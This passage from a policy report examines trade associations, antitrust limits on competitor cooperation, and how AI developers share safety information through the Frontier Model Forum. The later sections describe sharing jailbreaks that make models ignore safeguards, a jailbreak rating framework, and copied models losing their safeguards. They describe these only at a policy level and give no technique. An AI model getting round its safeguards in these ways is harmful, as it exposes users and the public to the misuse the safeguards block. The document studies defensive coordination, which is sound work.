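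Exposure to associations made large rivals, and rivals with few other competitors, less likely to sell in the same state. Small rivals tended to move into the same states together. The researchers found no record of any agreement, and they think conversations on the sidelines of meetings are a more likely cause than the associations' official business. They have stronger evidence that efficiency improved than that prices rose.

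Membership may also change what executives want. Cabezon and colleagues found that it leads companies to tie executives' pay more closely to the performance of the whole industry and less to beating rivals. An executive paid this way has a personal reason to support a position that helps every firm, including competitors.

### The case for speaking together

Association staff reject the charge that they serve a few companies. One told Fagan-Watson's team, "Anything we do is agreed by the membership". Most large companies seem to find associations useful, since 77% of the world's 500 largest told CDP they used them to influence climate policy. Governments benefit too, since an official can hear one worked-out view instead of fifty and may trust it more because it comes from a whole sector.

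A small solvent maker cannot afford an office in Brussels or a toxicologist to read a draft directive. Its association can supply both and warn it years before a rule takes effect. The Erb Institute's *Trade Association-Member Collaboration for Sustainability Policy* describes the American Cleaning Institute, which represents makers of cleaning products, as offering members this kind of early warning, based on data and science. Regulators also need to know whether a valve exists that can meet a draft rule, and the companies that use such valves are best placed to tell them. The same expertise gives an association influence that outsiders find hard to check. A campaigner told Fagan-Watson's team that chances to lobby increase as a debate becomes more technical.

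Some associations ask for stricter policy. While other industries resisted EU climate proposals, the electricity industry's association, Eurelectric, called for a cut in emissions of at least 40% between 1990 and 2030. More recently, 36 companies expressed interest in a pilot project to move their European associations towards supporting renewable power and energy efficiency. Volans' *Trade association mobilisation campaign* says that the organisers chose those subjects partly because many companies already agreed about them. This choice avoids a veto by members who disagree, but it does not address the harder disputes.

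Competitors can also form a new association that reluctant firms cannot block. In early 2023 five cement and lime makers in northern England set up the Peak Cluster, which plans to pipe their carbon dioxide to a depleted gas field under the Irish Sea. *Cheaper by the Cluster?* (Pike, 2026) estimates that the project would remove about 3 million tonnes a year, just under 1% of British emissions. No company could afford the pipeline alone, and one sustainability director described the approach as "cooperation now, compete later." Free riding is also less of a problem than usual, because a plant without a connection gets no benefit, while members expect to pay less under Britain's carbon pricing.

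Pike found that companies were more likely to join such groups if their plants were close to other heavy emitters. Members also became 20 percentage points more likely than other regulated firms to mention decarbonisation in their annual reports. This change in reporting is easier to establish than any cut in emissions, because the Peak Cluster's network will take years to build.

### A code instead of a law

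An association that wants to stop a law can offer self-regulation in its place, as tobacco companies tried with advertising codes and Canadian chemical makers tried with Responsible Care. Self-regulation can cost an industry less than the law would, even if the code is expensive.

Suppose the solvent makers face a proposed law that would cost them $100 million, and it has a 0.5 chance of passing. Their expected cost is $50 million. A voluntary code would cost them $20 million and cut the chance of the law to 0.1. Their expected cost is then

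20 + 0.1 × 100 = $30 million,

so the code saves them $20 million. In general, a code that costs c and lowers the chance of a law costing L from p<sub>0</sub> to p<sub>1</sub> is worth adopting if

c < (p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)L.

Here the firms would pay anything up to $40 million.

Whether the neighbours gain depends on how well the code works. Suppose the law would prevent 100 illnesses a year. Without the code, the neighbours can expect the law to prevent 0.5 × 100 = 50. With the code, they have a 0.9 chance of getting only the code and a 0.1 chance of getting the law anyway.

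| Illnesses the code prevents | Expected total prevented with the code | Compared with 50 without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 × 20 + 10 = 28 | The neighbours lose |
| 44 | 0.9 × 44 + 10 ≈ 50 | No real difference |
| 60 | 0.9 × 60 + 10 = 64 | The neighbours gain |

The firms save the same $20 million in every row. This code costs a fifth as much as the law, so it would probably prevent too few illnesses if every dollar spent prevented the same number. It could still prevent 60 if the firms know which few repairs prevent most of the illnesses.

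Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain why a code would make a law less likely. In their model, firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay to organise a campaign, and if they do, the two sides compete to influence the law. The firms therefore try to clean up just enough that a campaign isn't worth the cost to consumers.

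For example, suppose the law is worth $80 million to the neighbours, a campaign has an even chance of winning it, and campaigning costs them $25 million. They expect to gain 0.5 × 80 − 25 = $15 million, so they campaign. Now suppose the firms adopt a code worth $30 million to the neighbours. The law would add only $50 million, and an even chance of that is worth $25 million, which just covers the cost of the campaign. The neighbours don't campaign, and they get $30 million from the code, twice what they expected to gain by campaigning without it. The firms avoid the law, and neither side spends money on lobbying.

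Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found conditions under which self-regulation leaves both sides better off in this way. They also found that toxic releases fell faster in American states with more members of conservation groups, where companies had more reason to fear a law. The food industry seems to have responded to similar pressure. In *The shift in framing of food and beverage product reformulation*, Scott and Nixon (2017) studied 278 American newspaper articles from 1980 to 2015 and concluded that companies' voluntary recipe changes probably followed a growing threat of new policies and lawsuits.

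The neighbours gain only if they can judge what the code is worth. A code that appears to deliver $30 million of benefits but delivers $5 million would stop the campaign just as well, and leave the neighbours worse off than if they had fought. Chemical companies' neighbours could hardly judge Responsible Care in its early years, when only a consultant knew how each firm had graded itself. *Healthy people and healthy profits?*, a paper on industries whose products cause chronic disease, accepts that voluntary action costs governments little and may win better compliance than a badly enforced law. That advantage also depends on somebody checking whether firms comply.

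A code can also outlast the threat that produced it, but the firms then have less reason to follow it. Suppose an election cuts the chance of the solvent law to 0.1 even if the firms drop the code. Keeping the code could then save them at most $10 million, by removing that remaining chance, which is half of what the code costs them.

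## What may competitors agree about safety under the law?

A voluntary safety code is an agreement among competitors, and American competition (antitrust) law has restricted such agreements since the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 of the Act bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the reason for them, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit production.

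Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. Whoever sues must first show that the agreement harms competition, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can answer that it also improves competition, but they still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have done as much good. Suppose the solvent makers pay for a joint study of leaking valves, and each stays free to buy any valve it likes. They would almost certainly win. They would probably lose if they also promised that nobody would install a better valve before 2030, because they would have stopped competing on safety.

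Executives who fix prices can go to prison for up to ten years. Injured customers can sue for three times what they lost.

### What members may tell one another

Two Supreme Court cases involving wood industry associations set the limits on sharing information. In *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), 365 hardwood producers had joined their association's "Open Competition Plan". In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925), the association's 22 members made about 70% of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring.

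| | Hardwood, 1921 | Flooring, 1925 |
|---|---|---|
| What members received | Each rival's sales, with prices and buyers' names | Summaries of past sales, prices and stocks, without members' names |
| What they did at meetings | The plan's manager urged them not to produce too much | They did not discuss future prices |
| Result | Illegal | Lawful |

Although the hardwood producers had signed no agreement on prices, the Court inferred one from the reports, the warnings about overproduction and the steep rise in prices. Justice Brandeis dissented because he thought such statistics helped small mills compete without merging.

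Accident records usually resemble the flooring makers' summaries, since they describe the past and contain little about prices. But some safety information is also commercial. If a solvent maker tells its rivals that it will close a plant in March to replace valves, they learn that solvent will be scarce then.

### Safety as a reason not to compete

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, dangerous bridges and buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a court could not excuse a restraint on the ground that competition itself is harmful. The ban also covered simple projects, not just risky ones. But the Court accepted that professional rules may be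 lawful if they help competition to work, as a rule against misleading bids might.

The Justice Department had already applied similar thinking to cars in 1969, when it sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing to hold back devices that reduced smog. The companies settled that year without admitting the charge. The tobacco companies' 1953 promise not to advertise safer cigarettes looks like the same kind of agreement, although the federal government eventually sued them for fraud.

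Competitors have much more freedom when they lobby together. In the 1950s a group of railroads hired a publicity firm to campaign against truckers in Pennsylvania. The firm passed off the railroads' material as the views of independent groups, and the governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act did not apply. Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even if their aim is to hurt a rival.

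That protection does not extend to private bodies that write safety standards. Many American states and cities adopt the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes. In 1980 a maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, asked the association to approve its product alongside steel. Steel conduit makers, led by Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

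Allied Tube lost in the Supreme Court in 1988, even though it and its allies had broken none of the association's rules and there was some scientific reason to fear that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes in tall buildings. The Court reasoned that rivals may set standards together only because fair procedures stop those with a financial interest from biasing the result, and that packing the meeting had defeated those procedures.

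### How Europe differs

European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101 of its main treaty allows an exception. To qualify, companies must show that their agreement improves production or promotes technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that it restricts no more than necessary, and that enough competition remains. This gives them more room than American law does to argue that a restriction does more good than harm.

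Few safety agreements that hold back technology could meet that test. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. The Commission also told the companies what they could lawfully have agreed on, such as a common design for the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid tank.

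### When safety work leads to lawsuits

Working on safety through an association can also make it easier for injured people to sue. *Hall v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours* (1972) involved 13 children injured in 12 separate accidents by blasting caps, the small charges that set off explosives. Their lawyers could not tell which company had made each cap, so they sued the trade association and six manufacturers, which made up nearly the whole American industry.

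The judge let the case go ahead. Biddle, Green and colleagues, in *Industry Standards As a Source Of Liability For Trade Associations*, explain that he was willing to hold companies jointly responsible if there were few of them, they all knew the risks and they could have worked together to reduce them. If the companies left safety research and decisions about warnings to their association, that could help prove that they controlled the risk jointly. Courts have rarely extended the idea, and in 1980 California's Supreme Court refused to apply it to some 200 makers of a drug.

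The chemical industry's association worded Responsible Care so that nobody could easily use it against members in court. Members had to take part and make continuous progress, but the association described its codes as guidance and told them, "There are no 'right' answers as to what must be done." A company could comply by using less office paper. When a plaintiff argued that Dow had broken the programme's standards, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that they were too general to count as standards, writing that the language "paints with a broad brush." An Alabama court had reached a similar conclusion about Eastman Chemical in 1995. Biddle and his colleagues, who advise defendants, recommend that associations write "guidelines" or "principles" and avoid the word "standards".

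More exact rules carry more legal risk. The National Spa and Pool Institute, an American trade association, set minimum dimensions for a type of swimming pool and specified a diving board for it. In 1974 its consultant warned that the water might not slow divers enough to keep them from hitting the bottom. The institute kept the standard because it had heard of few injuries, and issued a brochure advising divers to steer upwards.

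In 1991 Shawn Meneely, aged 16, broke his neck diving into such a pool. A Washington State appeals court ruled in 2000 that the institute had taken on a duty to warn divers and had failed to meet it. A New Jersey court had decided the opposite in 1987, partly because the institute could not force its members to comply. Facing more such claims, the institute filed for bankruptcy in August 2002. It lost in Washington because it had kept a standard that it had reason to think was dangerous, not simply because it had a standard. A cautious lawyer could still read these cases as a reason to write as little as possible.

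### The guidance that disappeared

From 2000, companies could consult federal guidelines on working with competitors. Foley's *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2025) lists joint research, information sharing and some trade association activities among the subjects they covered. The guidelines also included "safety zones", which generally protected partners with a combined market share of 20% or less.

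The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), the FTC voted three to two, and the agencies said the document did not account for artificial intelligence and created safe harbours with no basis in law. They advised companies to read the statutes and the cases instead. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2024), Bedoya defended the decision, saying the guidance was out of date.

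Under a new administration, the Justice Department and the FTC asked in February 2026 what should replace it. They were still working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

In *Collaboration Guidelines* (20 May 2026), 52 trade associations, including the American Chemistry Council and the American Petroleum Institute, asked for a safety zone of their own. They wanted the agencies to declare that belonging to an association and lobbying through it are not evidence of a conspiracy, and that an association's involvement "raises no additional antitrust concerns".

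Courts already accept most of the request about membership and lobbying. The broader claim goes too far, because the hardwood producers used their association to limit competition, and Hoberg and Neretina found signs that large rivals in the same associations avoid one another's territory. The associations also quoted the *Maple Flooring* ruling as calling trade associations "beneficial to the industry and to consumers", but in the ruling those words describe activities the government had not challenged, such as joint advertising.

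The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked the agencies for a safe harbour covering AI safety and security. The safe harbour would not protect agreements that merely fix prices or output.

### Three things AI developers might agree

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law may deter AI developers from useful joint work. Their legal risk depends on what they agree to.

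A developer that finds a prompt that makes its chatbot ignore its safety rules, and suspects the prompt would work on other companies' chatbots, can tell those companies with little legal risk. The information concerns a defect and leaves every company free to set its own prices and release dates. In 2014 the agencies said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law, and they kept that statement when they withdrew the guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute points out that the statement deals with technical data, such as attackers' internet addresses, and does not adequately cover tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, who have agreed to share such information, would be safer if they kept product plans out of the same conversations.

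Suppose that three large developers agree on a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason, since a common test lets customers compare models. But if the test needs equipment that only the three companies own, and they persuade cloud providers to turn away any model that has not passed it, smaller rivals could claim, as in Allied Tube, that the three had rigged the standard. Letting outsiders help write the test and publishing the reasons for it would make that charge harder to prove.

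Developers can reduce the risk further under existing law by registering a joint research project with the agencies. If they lose a lawsuit over the project, they then face only actual damages instead of triple damages. In 2004, Congress extended this protection to bodies that write standards, but not to the companies that help write them. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate about exemptions suggests.

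An agreement to delay a release is much harder to defend, because a court could see it as a plain limit on output. Developers who argued that competition makes everybody careless would be repeating the engineers' losing argument. They would have a better case if the delay were short and served a lawful joint project, such as each company promising not to release a model until it had taken the agreed test. Any company may still delay its own model, and the companies may together ask Congress to require a delay.

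Four people who pay for AI subscriptions have sued over an alleged agreement among AI developers to slow down together. The evidence is mostly public, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. The plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually or asking for regulation. They will have to show that the endorsements amounted to a commitment, since rivals can hold the same opinion without agreeing to act on it.

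The possible cost is large enough to worry a company's lawyers. Suppose a court found that a six-month delay had made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less to 10 million people. Each subscriber would have lost $6, for a total of $60 million, and the companies would owe $180 million because antitrust damages are tripled. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from one company, which could not make the others pay a share.

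### The fight over an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. The antitrust exemptions proposed in Congress would not go as far as letting companies agree to slow down together. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill in July to exempt AI companies that share information about threats (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Lawfare, a website on law and national security, suggests copying the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

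Antitrust officials have been wary. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI without unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations could keep out new competitors (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of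 the AI Frontier*.

Ferguson's suspicion fits the history of industry lobbying. But it is a stronger objection to an exemption for delays than to an exemption for sharing vulnerabilities, because sharing them would do little to keep new companies out if those companies could receive the information too.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports what a panel of unnamed antitrust experts said in November. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One argued that the engineers' case may bar officials from weighing safety against lost competition. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter could reassure developers about a shared test, but it would not stop their customers from suing.

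## What do AI developers share through their consortia?

Antitrust law lets rival AI developers warn one another about many dangers, and they do so mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this consortium in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six members exchange confidential information about weaknesses in their models and about people who try to misuse them. They also publish joint guidance on which dangers developers should test for and how to respond to the results.

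### Six members and a small budget

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees pay for its work and their representatives sit on its board. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six member companies paid equal shares, each would have paid $500,000 in 2025, a small sum for companies of their size. Biosafety specialists from inside and outside the companies meet in a working group, but most board members deal with governments for their employers. Four of the six board members in 2025 had policy, public affairs or global affairs in their job titles.

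In *Our purpose*, part of the Frontier Model Forum's 2023 launch announcement, the founders promised an advisory board whose members would have a range of backgrounds and perspectives. The Forum still promised such a board on its website in 2024, but its current description of its governance does not mention one. The Canadian chemical makers, by contrast, had a panel of unpaid outsiders review every draft of their safety codes.

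A company must accept much of the Frontier Model Forum's view of risk before it can join. Under the 2024 criteria in the Forum's *Membership*, an applicant had to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose "both public safety and societal risks," publish guidelines for assessing and reducing them, show that its safety reviews could delay a release, and promise three years of funding. A developer that thought the dangers were exaggerated could not easily join and argue the point from inside.

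The Forum has the tax status of a business league, as many trade associations do, but it has a policy against lobbying. In June, its executive director told a congressional subcommittee that the testimony would not advocate specific policies (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Meserole nevertheless urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information rather than create entirely new ones, and asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. American disclosure rules do not treat testimony to Congress as lobbying, so the Forum kept to its policy while telling lawmakers what would suit its members. On the day the Forum launched, Fagan, a commentator interviewed by Fortune (2023), said that policymakers, not the companies, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

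The Forum publishes guidance but does not enforce it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan a separate body modelled on FINRA.

### The agreement of March 2025

Before its members had a formal agreement, the Frontier Model Forum passed on warnings case by case. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Lawyers and technical staff then spent about a year working out what members could share routinely. All the members signed the resulting agreement, which covers three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

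| Category | Examples | What it might reveal to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data | How a company's safeguards work |
| Threats | Suspected attackers, their methods and signs of an attack | Little about the company's products |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously | What an unreleased model can do |

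Sharing vulnerabilities can save a lot of time. Suppose a new jailbreak works on all six companies' models, and each company has a 20% chance of noticing it in any month. A company working alone would take five months on average to find it. If the six search independently and tell one another at once, the chance that at least one of them finds it in a given month is

1 − 0.8<sup>6</sup> ≈ 74%,

so all six would know about it after about six weeks on average.

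In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories, with examples including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance and build test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Its *Privacy Notice* also lists safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests or answers, and says that members occasionally share information about users' prompts.

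The Forum published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many jailbreaks members exchanged or whether one company supplied most of them. None of its examples concerned a dangerous capability. The Forum may simply have been discreet, but the omission is also what one would expect from the Nanchang experiment. A jailbreak resembles the savings tip that managers shared freely, while news of what an unreleased model can do would help a competitor plan.

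### Sharing is not reporting

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes the Forum's information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Companies share information voluntarily and continuously, usually before anything has gone wrong. They report an incident to an authority after a specific event, normally because a law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage. Two days after publishing the paper, the Forum told a government workshop that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

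The distinction matters most for near misses. Suppose a developer's safeguards block a man who has spent a week trying to get help with a nerve agent. Nobody is hurt, but the other five companies would want to know how he worded his requests. The Forum argues that voluntary channels suit such cases better than compulsory ones, because companies will share less if each disclosure could trigger a duty to report or a penalty. It also wants the companies that would have to report to help define what counts as an incident. They know the systems best, but they would also benefit from a definition that excluded incidents that embarrass them.

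Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or tests. The Forum describes no penalty for a member that receives warnings but shares none, so it relies on trust among six companies that deal with one another regularly.

Confidentiality has drawbacks, as the nuclear industry found at Peach Bottom. Meserole testified, however, that many AI developers also have voluntary channels to the US government. The Forum itself is exploring ways to share information with governments.

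### Copying a model through its answers

A company can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but they call distillation adversarial when an outsider does it on a large scale in breach of their terms of service.

In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Forum's own documents support the report but don't confirm it. Its *Publications* include a brief on adversarial distillation dated 23 February 2026, six weeks before the story. In June, Meserole told Congress, in a note to the request for clearer rules on sharing, that guidance on adversarial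 distillation would be "especially valuable". But neither that testimony nor the February update and May brief lists copying among the subjects on which members have exchanged information.

Meserole presented copying as a security problem for two reasons. Foreign rivals could use it to catch up and then turn the copied abilities against the United States. A copied model may also keep a dangerous ability but lose the safeguards, and if whoever made the copy releases it openly, anyone can run it without supervision.

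Both dangers are plausible. But the companies would lose customers to a cheap copy even if it were safe, so they would probably want to stop copying anyway. This makes the case a poor test of whether rivals will cooperate on safety when doing so is against their own interests. It does show how companies can come to treat competitors, as well as attackers, as "threats".

### The Forum's account of the danger

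In its published guidance, the Forum has a distinct risk framing, with choices in all four parts.

| Part of the framing | The Forum's choice | What it mostly leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Severe harm from biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks, and from models acting autonomously | Everyday harms such as discrimination or bad medical advice |
| Measure | Whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards | How many people a model has harmed |
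| Standard of proof | Tests of what the model can do | Records of complaints and accidents |
| Responsibility | The developer, which tests its own models and adds safeguards | An outside body that can stop a release |

The Forum's framing is far more precautionary than the vinyl chloride makers' was, because a failed test can count against a model before anyone gets hurt. But a test finds only what its designers look for. The Forum supports a $12 million AI Safety Fund, paid for by its four founding members and philanthropists. The fund helped produce the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions check whether a model can help solve practical problems in work with viruses. Outside specialists wrote the test, which is an advantage, but if every developer relied on it, they would all miss the same problems.

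In a more reassuring part of his testimony, Meserole told Congress that the cyber abilities of new models had followed a long trend and should not have surprised anyone. His evidence included a forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software engineering test would reach 87% by early 2026. Leading models scored about 80% at the start of that year, and Anthropic's Mythos later scored 93%. The forecast was good, but it concerned fixing software, which is quite different from attacking a defended network. The conclusion also suits the consortium's members, since a predictable danger seems to call for better use of existing arrangements rather than new ones.

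The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained in its 2025 AI Safety Index (summarised in *Wrapping up 2025*) that companies were racing to build smarter-than-human systems without explicit plans for controlling them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that most companies do not explain why they exclude risks such as harmful manipulation from their frameworks. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, such as severity and irreversibility, but do not show how the excluded risks fail to meet them.

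The Forum says it deliberately limited its sharing agreement to a short list of severe risks, which brings together the teams that work on them and gives members information they can use. It also says that channels built for AI in general cannot easily handle these risks. These are sound reasons for limiting a mailing list of specialists, but weaker ones for limiting a company's whole safety policy or a law. California and New York require developers to address catastrophic risks, which they define as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot whose bad advice killed one person a month could continue indefinitely without meeting that definition.

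### How alike are the safety frameworks?

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, and six of them belonged to the Forum. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists which elements each framework contains. The following counts separate Forum members from non-members.

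| Element | Members (of 6) | Non-members (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release, accountability and a process for updates | 6 | 6 |
| Security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 6 | 5 |
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 6 | 3 |
| Set times for testing | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |
| Testing designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 6 | 1 |

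Members' frameworks are therefore more complete and more alike. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The six members averaged 24% and the six non-members 14%. SaferAI had helped the highest-scoring non-member, the Emirati company G42, write its framework. The scores measure written promises, so a careful company that published little would score badly.

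The two groups also cover somewhat different risks. All six Forum members cover chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and all but Meta cover the automation of AI research or self-improvement. Only Cohere and NVIDIA, which are not members, include unlawful discrimination. Cohere also covers the sexual exploitation of children.

The companies' thresholds are less alike than they first appear. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording used by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and finds that their thresholds "differ substantially". For cyberattacks, OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds to expected harm on a severe scale, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not DeepMind's. Anthropic tests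 for cyber abilities but has no cyber threshold. Its earlier policy had put off setting one, and in February 2026 it dropped the category. The three companies came closest on automated AI research, where the paper proposes one minimum standard that covers all of their wording.

If one company adopts a vaguer threshold than its rivals, it can release a model sooner while still claiming to have kept a similar safety promise, which puts pressure on the others to follow. Some companies also judge their own risks relative to what competitors have released, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

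### Did the Forum make them alike?

The order of events suggests that the Forum did not originate safety frameworks. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By August 2024, METR could compare three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Forum published its first brief on the components of these frameworks in November 2024, and the brief mainly described what existing ones had in common.

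Governments then spread the idea at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Four more joined later. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. The summit reached companies outside the Forum, including Cohere and the South Korean firm Naver. All six Forum members kept the promise, but at least six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not by the end of 2025. Pressure from fellow members may explain part of that difference, but members are also bigger and more closely watched, and they had to publish safety guidelines to join the Forum.

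Imitation and shared staff are plausible causes too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and METR's founder had worked at OpenAI, so ideas could travel between the three organisations without a consortium, though this does not prove that any particular threshold did. The wording on biological weapons suggests a common origin outside the Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic both set a threshold at helping people with only basic technical training, and the Forum reported in May 2025 that an industry consensus on such a threshold was emerging. But Magic and G42, which were not members, had similar thresholds that referred to helping a "non-expert" and someone with knowledge of introductory biology.

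The best test of whether the Forum spreads ideas among its members would be to compare them with similar outsiders before and after a common text appears, but the outsiders are mostly smaller companies with weaker models. In February 2026, the Forum published a technical report on managing cyber risks in safety frameworks, and in the same month Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its own framework, which is evidence against strong influence.

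The Forum's role so far looks much like that of the Canadian accountants' institutes, which lent respectability to what the largest firms were already doing. It has published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, and its guidance may matter more once others build on it. ANSI (2026), which coordinates American technical standards, has announced work on a national standard for managing frontier AI risks and quoted Meserole in support. California law and the European Union's code of practice also call for safety frameworks, so future similarities between firms' frameworks may come from their lawyers reading the same rules.

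The Frontier Model Forum has also begun to write its own measure. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a common method for rating how dangerous a cyber jailbreak is, based on what it unlocks, how widely it works, and how easy it is to find and use. The Forum will check whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The members had no agreed method before, so if each company later changes how it ranks its jailbreaks, that would be much clearer evidence of the Forum's influence than the safety frameworks are.

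### Bodies with other members

The Forum's founders also promised to support two broader bodies, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons. Several large technology companies founded the Partnership in 2016, and it includes universities, charities and news organisations as well as firms. MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for comparing the speed of AI hardware, released a safety test for chatbots called AILuminate in December 2024. The test covers twelve kinds of harm, including hate speech, self-harm, child exploitation and weapons of mass destruction. Some AI companies therefore work together on everyday harms, but they do so outside the Forum, which specialises in frontier models. MLCommons also helped produce *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo that compares developers' frameworks with international risk management standards and looks for ways to connect them.

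China's AI Industry Alliance is closer to the state, since a research institute under the industry ministry runs its secretariat. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed its commitments to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and study frontier risks. These overlap with the Seoul commitments but do not require companies to publish their own capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, so outsiders cannot compare their thresholds with those of American developers.

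No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership, but it has not said whether Chinese companies could take part.

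## Do the AI industry's lobbying groups say the same as its safety bodies?

The Frontier Model Forum writes guidance on severe AI risks and has a policy against lobbying, but at least four of its six members also support TechNet, a trade association of technology executives that campaigns over AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic have joined TechNet, and the heads of global affairs at Google and Amazon sit on its executive council.

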